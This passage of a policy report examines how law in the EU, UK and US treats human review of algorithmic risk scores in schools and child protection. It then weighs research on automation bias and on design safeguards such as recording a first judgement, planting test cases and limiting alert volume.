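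Child protection tools are harder to classify because the Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive and has no entry for child protection. A tool that ranks families for limited early help would probably fall under the entry for essential public services. A tool that selects families for investigation fits that entry less clearly, because an investigation is not a service that families apply for, although it may lead to one. The European Commission treats software that flags benefit claims for further investigation as high-risk, since the extra scrutiny can delay or stop a payment. A lawyer could argue that the same reasoning applies to a maltreatment score that affects access to support. The list separately covers tools that the police use to assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime.

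The AI Act's entry for detecting pupils' prohibited behaviour applies to tests, so it does not clearly cover year-round scanning of their writing. The ban on inferring emotions does not clearly cover it either, because the Commission reads that ban as limited to biometric data, such as faces, voices and typing patterns. The ban on social scoring might cover a points system like Gladsaxe's if it led officials to treat families in unjustified or disproportionate ways. The GDPR applies to a system that uses personal data, whatever its status under the AI Act.

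The bans on emotion inference and social scoring have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed many of them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the list, including those in education and essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then can have a grace period unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event, according to the legal blog datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A state school could therefore use older software that doesn't meet the Article 14 standard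 for more than two years after the duties begin.

### The UK test

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

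The Act generally allows such decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter rules apply to significant decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. These need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A decision that relies on public interest must also be required or authorised by law, or be necessary for a contract.

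For the intelligence services, the same Act uses a weaker test, which is met if a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The counsellor had that opportunity. The ordinary test requires more, according to draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists five criteria, which the table applies to the invented case.

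| What the reviewer should do or have | The counsellor's 20 seconds |
|---|---|
| Review the decision at a point where this can affect the result | The timing was right, but she hardly reviewed anything |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Yes |
| Have the discretion and authority to change it | Yes, if the school lets her reject flags |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Depends on the school |
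| Take into account the relevant data | No, because the hospital letter was in the unopened file |

The ICO wants reviewers to meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. Organisations should also record how the reviewer was involved. The ICO warns that a decision with little effect on most people may significantly affect a child. The boy's move would therefore probably count as a significant, solely automated decision. The school would then owe his family all four safeguards, and if the software used his health data, the stricter rules would also apply.

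A simple rule might fall outside these provisions, because the ICO's view is that software applying a rule a person has already set is not making its own decision. A school could use this argument if it flags every pupil who misses 10% of lessons, but not if it uses a model that weighs many facts about each pupil.

The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. If the counsellor had read the file for ten minutes and still confirmed the move, the family would have lost the specific right to contest it, though they could still have asked to see the boy's data and correct errors. Schools and councils therefore have a reason to describe a hurried check as meaningful involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply that term inconsistently.

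Different provisions apply when the police process data to enforce the law. The police can withhold the safeguards if, for example, informing someone would obstruct an investigation, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

The guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026), and *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published on 13 November, still described the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that define which cases do or do not involve a meaningful human role.

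### The United States

Federal law regulates what schools and agencies do to people more than how they use software. The table shows what three bodies of law would offer the boy.

| Law | What it offers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional due process | Notice and a chance to respond if the school suspends him | A change of class usually gives no right to a hearing |
| Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) | His parents can see his education records and ask the school to correct them | Any requirement that a person review a score |
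| Disability law | A group that knows him must use several sources of information, if he may need special support because of a disability | The same protection for other pupils |

The Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process limits how a state may take away someone's liberty or property. Under the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. Parents have a very strong interest in keeping their child, so the state must give them a hearing if it removes the child. An investigation alone usually does not entitle them to one. A federal funding law requires states to have investigators tell parents at first contact what the allegations are, but it does not require investigators to tell them about a risk score.

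Courts have been more willing to question a secret score when it threatens something the Constitution protects. In 2017 a federal judge allowed Houston teachers to pursue a due process claim because they could lose their jobs over scores from a secret formula, which they could not check. The case later settled. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a secret risk score in sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings. A school or agency that treats a score as one factor among several is therefore in a stronger legal position, though neither court specified how careful the human's review must be.

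FERPA's right to seek correction of a record helps parents less with a prediction than with a wrong absence record. Schools can refuse to change a judgement, such as which grade a student deserved, and a school could argue that a risk score is also a judgement. The parents could then ask for a hearing and, if they lost, add a statement to the file. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that they cannot sue under the Act.

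Disability law may help the boy most. If his illness is a disability that may require special support, federal rules under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act require the school to document and carefully consider information from several sources before it places him. A counsellor who decided alone, without opening his file, would not meet that standard. The Americans with Disabilities Act also bars public bodies from using methods that have the effect of discriminating against disabled people, including parents, which is why the behavioural health records in Allegheny County's model raised a legal question.

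State AI laws fill little of the gap. A Texas law in force since January 2026 bans developing or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. It also requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI, but the boy never interacts with the school's software. Since 2024, Connecticut has required state agencies to assess AI systems before introducing them, which covers its child protection department but not local school districts. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have let people correct their data and appeal important decisions, including some in education, but lawmakers postponed it before it took effect. In many districts, the 20-second confirmation would probably break no rule unless the boy had a disability.

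### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks even a well-drafted oversight rule is likely to fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that staff keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input.

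His first objection is that all of these policies depend on oversight that people mostly cannot provide. Research shows that people are poor at judging an algorithm's accuracy and prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Training and explanations have not reliably solved these problems. On this view, giving the counsellor ten minutes would satisfy the ICO but might not improve the decision.

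Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes people more willing to accept a bad system. An agency can answer complaints about errors or bias by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person, who usually did not choose the software and may have had little time to question it. Omnilert made the kind of argument that worries Green when it said, after the Kenwood incident, that its system had worked as designed because it sent the image to people for review.

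Green therefore proposes that agencies justify a system before they adopt it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its elected representatives would then review this justification and decide whether to approve the system. The boy's school would have to test whether its counsellors catch wrong flags in the time they have. If they did not, the school could not use their review as a reason to buy the software.

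Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, public bodies will have to assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before using it and describe their oversight arrangements. They will not have to obtain public approval or prove that those arrangements work.

### What a person may know that the software does not

The best reply to Green's first objection is that a reviewer can improve a decision by adding a fact the software lacked, even if she is no better than the software at calculating risk. Much of the experimental evidence on oversight comes from people who saw roughly the same facts as the algorithm and so had little to add.

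Suppose 60% of pupils with the boy's score would fail the year, and that 5% of those who would fail and 20% of those who would pass have a hospital letter on file. Out of 1,000 such pupils, 30 of the 600 who would fail have a letter, as do 80 of the 400 who would pass. A pupil with a letter therefore has a 30 in 110 chance of failing, or about 27%. A counsellor who finds the letter in the boy's file has good reason to reject the move, even if she knows nothing about how the model works, but she would have no basis for changing the 60% estimate if she saw only the score.

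Some evidence from practice supports this kind of oversight. The Colorado teams that appeared to make better decisions with a score had also heard the current allegation, which the model did not include. But this oversight works only if the reviewer has time to find such missing information and gives it the right weight.

The reply therefore weakens Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but most of his proposal still stands. A school that relies on its counsellors' knowledge should be able to say what information they have that the software lacks, and to test whether they use it. This requirement is more precise than "meaningful involvement", and a trial could show whether a school meets it.

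Public approval is the less convincing part of the proposal. Gladsaxe's vote showed that councillors may approve a system before anyone knows how accurate it is, so they need the evidence from Green's first stage before they vote. That evidence should also compare the system with the way staff already decide.

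## Ways to keep a judgement independent of the alert

An agency that relies on human review needs reviewers who not only have the final say but can also notice when an alert is wrong and act on what they notice. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) update their 2024 meta-analysis, which pooled 370 results, mostly on older kinds of AI. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The update covers 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same, with a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a shortfall of 0.35 against the better of the two.

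The 2024 figures are a better guide for risk scores, because the update excludes simple predictive models. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that, in the earlier result, adding a person typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better at the task, but the combination beat both when people were better. Human review is therefore more likely to help where staff know something that the software lacks, such as the current allegation.

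### How far the experiments carry over

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether someone will reoffend. Studies in which experts did their own kind of work found a much weaker effect or none. Similarly, *What is Human in Judgment?* reports that 9.0% of the general public's answers showed automation bias, compared with 3.9% of military cadets' answers.

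Trained staff may therefore be harder to mislead than the participants in the laboratory studies, though the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions on mammograms were experts too. A bigger obstacle to applying these experiments is that the AI in them is usually right, while many warning systems produce more false flags than correct ones. A design that gets people to accept more advice can therefore improve decisions in an experiment but do harm at a hotline.

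### Recording a first judgement

In one design, a worker enters a recommendation before seeing the score. The worker can then change the recommendation, and the software keeps both versions.

*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports an experiment on whether people do better if they try a problem themselves before consulting software. The 130 participants were given two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People without help got 33% right, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who could first try the puzzle alone got 67%. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, and people who tried the puzzle first consulted it about twice as often. They did better by relying on the software more, so the experiment cannot show whether making a judgement first protects people from bad advice.

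*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Giving their own opinion first did not help doctors overall. They scored 82%, against 85% for those who saw the AI's opinion first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so a doctor who held to a first opinion was often resisting good advice.

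Making a judgement before seeing the AI's advice helps more when the advice is wrong than when it is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten sets of decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. People kept their first answer 80% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, but switched only 34% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted it. Buçinca and Malaya (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that designs which force people to think first reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same designs also reduced their reliance on correct ones. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on mental health emergencies in which such a design failed to protect people's decisions from a biased AI.

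The case for recording a first judgement is therefore strongest where most flags are false. It is weaker where the score adds real information, since workers may defend their first view, as the teams in Douglas County did. Recording judgements both before and after workers see the score also lets an agency check later whether their changes were improvements. Giving an opinion first added only about a minute and a half per case among doctors who followed the instructions.

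The first screen should also let workers say that they don't know yet. At a hotline, that can be the right answer, because it leads someone to make another phone call. In two experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to guess 36% and 44% of the time. When people could ask an AI, they almost never declined, even when they were paid for accuracy.

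The worker's judgement can also influence the software. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers affected its analysis anyway. An agency whose software reads case notes would need to keep the worker's first judgement out of the notes until the software has finished.

### Withholding the score from later decision-makers

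Allegheny County and the large Colorado county hide the score from investigators so that they can form a separate judgement during the visit. Seeing the score would probably affect that judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. But the Colorado trials varied only what the screening teams saw, so they do not measure the effect of hiding the score from investigators. Investigators also know that a colleague thought the report worth a visit, so the score still has some influence on them through that decision.

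An investigator who has not seen a score cannot explain or correct it. An agency could partly solve this problem by showing the investigator the score after they have recorded a finding.

Hiding a score only in some cases is riskier. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested software that withheld its least reliable predictions from hospital clinicians. This reduced the harm from wrong predictions overall, but the clinicians missed more of the conditions that patients had. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. A screen that withholds a child's score should therefore show the reason, for example that the family's records contain too little information to support one.

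### Saying what the score leaves out

A note beside the score can list facts the score does not use, such as today's allegation. The worker then knows where human knowledge is most likely to matter.

The wording and timing of such a notice seem to matter more than its length. *AI Watchdog* tested warnings on 150 people who were planning a trip and a work presentation with a manipulative chatbot. Without a warning, people followed 71.7% of its recommendations. A warning at the moment of the recommendation cut this to 53.7%. Neither a briefing beforehand nor a warning that also required a written reply had a clear effect on what people did, though with only 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed modest effects. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) also found that a warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias. In the prescribing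 experiment, however, students who knew that alerts were occasionally wrong still followed bad ones.

An agency should not rely on a single training session. An on-screen notice costs almost nothing, but staff will probably stop reading one that never changes. A notice specific to the case, such as "This family moved here last month, so earlier reports may be missing," would be harder to ignore.

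An alert can also describe a risk without telling anyone what to do. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes an experiment on crisis calls in which some people read an instruction, such as to call the police, and others saw only a flag for a risk of violence. Instructions from a biased system strongly influenced people. A study in the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that people agreed with AI more often when it gave instructions than when it gave neutral information. These findings suggest that "high-risk protocol" would influence people more than a score of 18 would.

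### Do explanations help?

Explanations are meant to show why the software produced a result, for example by listing the facts that raised a score. The evidence on whether they help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, but this finding comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Buçinca and Malaya report that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance and may increase it. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. *Who Does What?* cites a study in which explanations led people to overestimate how accurate a language model was.

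Part of the disagreement may come from how easily people can check an explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected mistakes in a text. Full explanations reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions, and partial explanations helped less. These people could check an answer by adding up the length of a path or rereading a sentence, but nobody can check on the spot whether a court will remove a child within two years.

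An explanation of a risk score is most useful for checking its inputs. If the screen shows that four earlier reports raised the score, a worker can look them up and find that three came from the same malicious caller. The same explanation could also make a poor prediction look well supported, so an agency should test explanations on its own staff before relying on them as a safeguard.

### Giving reasons for agreeing

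*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring staff to give a reason for following the software as well as for departing from it, and auditing a sample of cases where they followed it to see whether they are approving alerts without checking them.

This advice has not been tested. The written reply in *AI Watchdog* had no detectable benefit, and staff in a hurry could paste the same sentence into every file. It might be more useful to ask staff which fact outside the score supports the decision, since an auditor can check their answer against the file. At two minutes each, writing reasons for 100 alerts would take more than three hours, so an agency may want to require them only for decisions with serious consequences.

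### Why a right to override may go unused

For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues spent eight months at a Wisconsin child welfare agency that served about 900 families. They watched 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. State rules required the agency to use a tool called CANS, in which caseworkers rate a child's needs. The software turns the ratings into a recommended type of foster home and a payment to the foster parents.

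Staff could officially depart from the payment by asking a supervisor to approve an extra amount for needs that the formula missed, but few had time to do this. As one supervisor put it, "everybody has too much to get done", and people seldom thought about the extra amount until the form was nearly due. The agency also judged caseworkers partly on whether they submitted the form on time.

So workers changed the ratings instead. Eighteen of the 20 people interviewed knew this happened. Some workers had good reasons. One child became severely depressed around the same holiday every year, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. The tool covered only the past 30 days, so staff raised the ratings in advance. But the false ratings stayed in children's records, and some children went to therapy they did not need.

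Fourteen of the 20 feared that such tools would become a "safe default", because questioning a result meant more work. A programme director said of new graduates, "They are happy to trust the machine to just get through the day". Saxena and Guha, who studied the same child welfare system for two years, add in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) that workers lose discretion to the tools but still have to answer for bad outcomes. If a child is later hurt, a worker who followed the software can cite its result, but one who overrode a warning has to defend the decision as their own.

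These studies describe the pressure but do not measure how many decisions it changed, and a payment formula differs from a maltreatment score. The lesson about procedure should still apply to hotline staff and teachers, because they also work under time pressure. Overriding an alert should take no more effort than agreeing with it, and managers should defend a worker whose override was reasonable and documented, even if the outcome is bad.

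### What an override rate leaves out

The number of overrides alone does not show that staff think for themselves, although agencies often cite it as evidence. Suppose two teams each receive 100 flags, of which 60 are wrong, and each team overrides 30. The careful team overrides only wrong flags. The other team overrides at random, so on average 18 of its overrides are correct and 12 dismiss a child who needed help.

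| | Careful team | Random team |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong flags overridden | 30 | 18 |
| Right flags overridden | 0 | 12 |
| Right flags kept | 40 | 28 |
| Share of remaining flags that are right | 57% | 40% |

The random team's flags are no more reliable after its review than before, and it has dropped 12 of the 40 children the software correctly identified. A report that gave only the override rate would make the two teams look equal. A rate close to zero is still a reason to investigate, but a rate of 30% is weak evidence of quality either way. The Wisconsin agency's records would have shown few overrides even though its staff regularly changed the results.

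To tell the teams apart, an agency has to know which flags were right. It can use test cases or follow up the cases that staff dismissed, though follow-up may miss harm when nobody visits.

### Deciding in a group

Colleagues may know something the first worker does not, and they can question a hasty agreement with the alert. The Wisconsin agency built a tool for such discussions called 7ei, in which a team discusses seven aspects of a child's life, such as relationships and the effects of trauma. The agency's leaders refused to combine these into one number because they thought staff would manipulate it. Seventeen of the 20 people interviewed valued the discussions, although 11 said the tool added to their workload. Saxena and colleagues mention a study that found better outcomes with 7ei, but they did not test this themselves.

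A group can also settle too early on the first opinion it hears. Berger and colleagues examined a method for avoiding this, in which one person and the AI judge a case separately. If they agree, the decision stands. If not, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated the method by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgements, rather than running it live. On average, it was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

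That result depends on the AI being accurate. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and in those the method did about 10 points better than ordinary advice. When the AI was wrong, the method did about 12 points worse, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. If these figures held for a set of flags of which only 40% were right, the method would do about 3 points worse than ordinary advice overall (0.4 × 10.4 − 0.6 × 11.9). A child protection agency should therefore not decide a case solely because one worker agrees with a weak model.

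The method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. It worked best when that person was a strong performer, so an agency with few experienced staff could save them for disagreements. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) found that the method needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than a majority vote among people. Full meetings take more staff time, since a team of five that discusses a report for 12 minutes uses an hour in total.

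### Opening some unflagged files

To look for children the software missed, an agency can have someone read a random sample of unflagged files mixed with flagged ones, without telling them which are which.

In the hypothetical group of 10,000 children described at the start, the software left 9,500 unflagged, including 100 who were at risk. A sample of 300 unflagged files would include about three of those 100 children on average, with a 4% chance of including none. If the reader found three, the true number missed could plausibly be from about 20 to 275. Reading the sample at ten minutes a file would take 50 hours.

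Sampling is therefore a poor way to help individual children, but a reasonable way to discover that a system misses far more cases than its supplier claimed. An agency can probably find more missed cases in the same time by reading extra files just below the threshold, where such cases are likely to be more common. Reviewers should use only records the agency may already consult, since an unflagged family has given no reason for a visit.

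### Limiting alerts to the time available

If reviewers have 30 hours a week and a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can handle 60 alerts a week. If the software sends 100, they must either cut each check to 18 minutes or leave 40 alerts unread. The agency can instead set the threshold so that the software sends about 60, much as New York reviews only as many investigations as its unit can handle.

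Hurried checks are also less independent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts who revised their estimates after seeing an AI's gave its figure nearly as much weight as their own, and time pressure increased the AI's influence.

The Wisconsin agency had a second tool with no such limit, and staff could not use their judgement to hold a case back. If a child over ten had three warning signs of sex trafficking, or one serious sign, staff had to refer the case to a specialist team. One team had to refer a 12-year-old boy whose history of sexual trauma it had known about for years. The specialists received so many unnecessary referrals that they had less time for the children who needed them.

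As in New York, the children who lose out under a limit are those just below the cut-off, so managers should treat a growing number of cases there as a reason to ask for more staff.

### Test cases with known answers

A manager can mix invented cases, or old ones with known outcomes, into the ordinary queue and attach a wrong score to some of them. The share of wrong scores that reviewers catch measures how well they detect errors, which the override rate does not. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites work on such exercises, called "reliance drills".

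Planted errors revealed how far radiologists' accuracy fell in the mammogram experiment. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Allegheny County's faulty scores provided a similar test by accident, but with real families.

Regular tests of staff may become more important as software improves. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters given a better AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters given a deliberately imperfect one. Agencies should not keep staff alert by giving them less accurate scores for real children, but they can plant errors in fictional cases.

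One round of tests is weak evidence about an individual worker. If a worker catches 14 of 20 wrong scores, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. The results are more useful for judging a team or a new screen design. Staff should know that tests happen, and a fictional case must never reach a family's record or the police. Schools with weapon detection could also test whether everyone who received an alert learns that it was cancelled, the step that failed in the response to the snack packet.

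### Hearing the family or pupil first

A parent or pupil can supply facts that neither the software nor the reviewer has, for example that the absences were hospital appointments, that the violent passage comes from a short story, or that the father in the record moved out two years ago. No experiment described here tested this safeguard. The closest support comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, as they do when software searches records and a worker talks to the family. But that comparison, too, was between different experiments, and none of them concerned families under suspicion.

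Conversations with families can also mislead staff. In Tsu, staff left the girl at home partly because her mother seemed willing to accept guidance. In Wisconsin, staff said families often withheld information because they saw caseworkers as agents of the state. High caseloads also meant that workers completing the CANS form usually spoke only to the foster parents, who had a financial interest in the answers, and not to teachers or others who knew the child. To hear the family properly, staff need to speak to the child separately and check what each person says.

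A school loses almost nothing by talking to the pupil before it acts on a failing grade or a dropout warning. The agency may have to act first when a message suggests that a pupil may attempt suicide that night, or when a parent may have caused an injury, because waiting or warning the parent could increase the danger. Someone with the power to reverse the decision should then hear the family as soon as that is safe.
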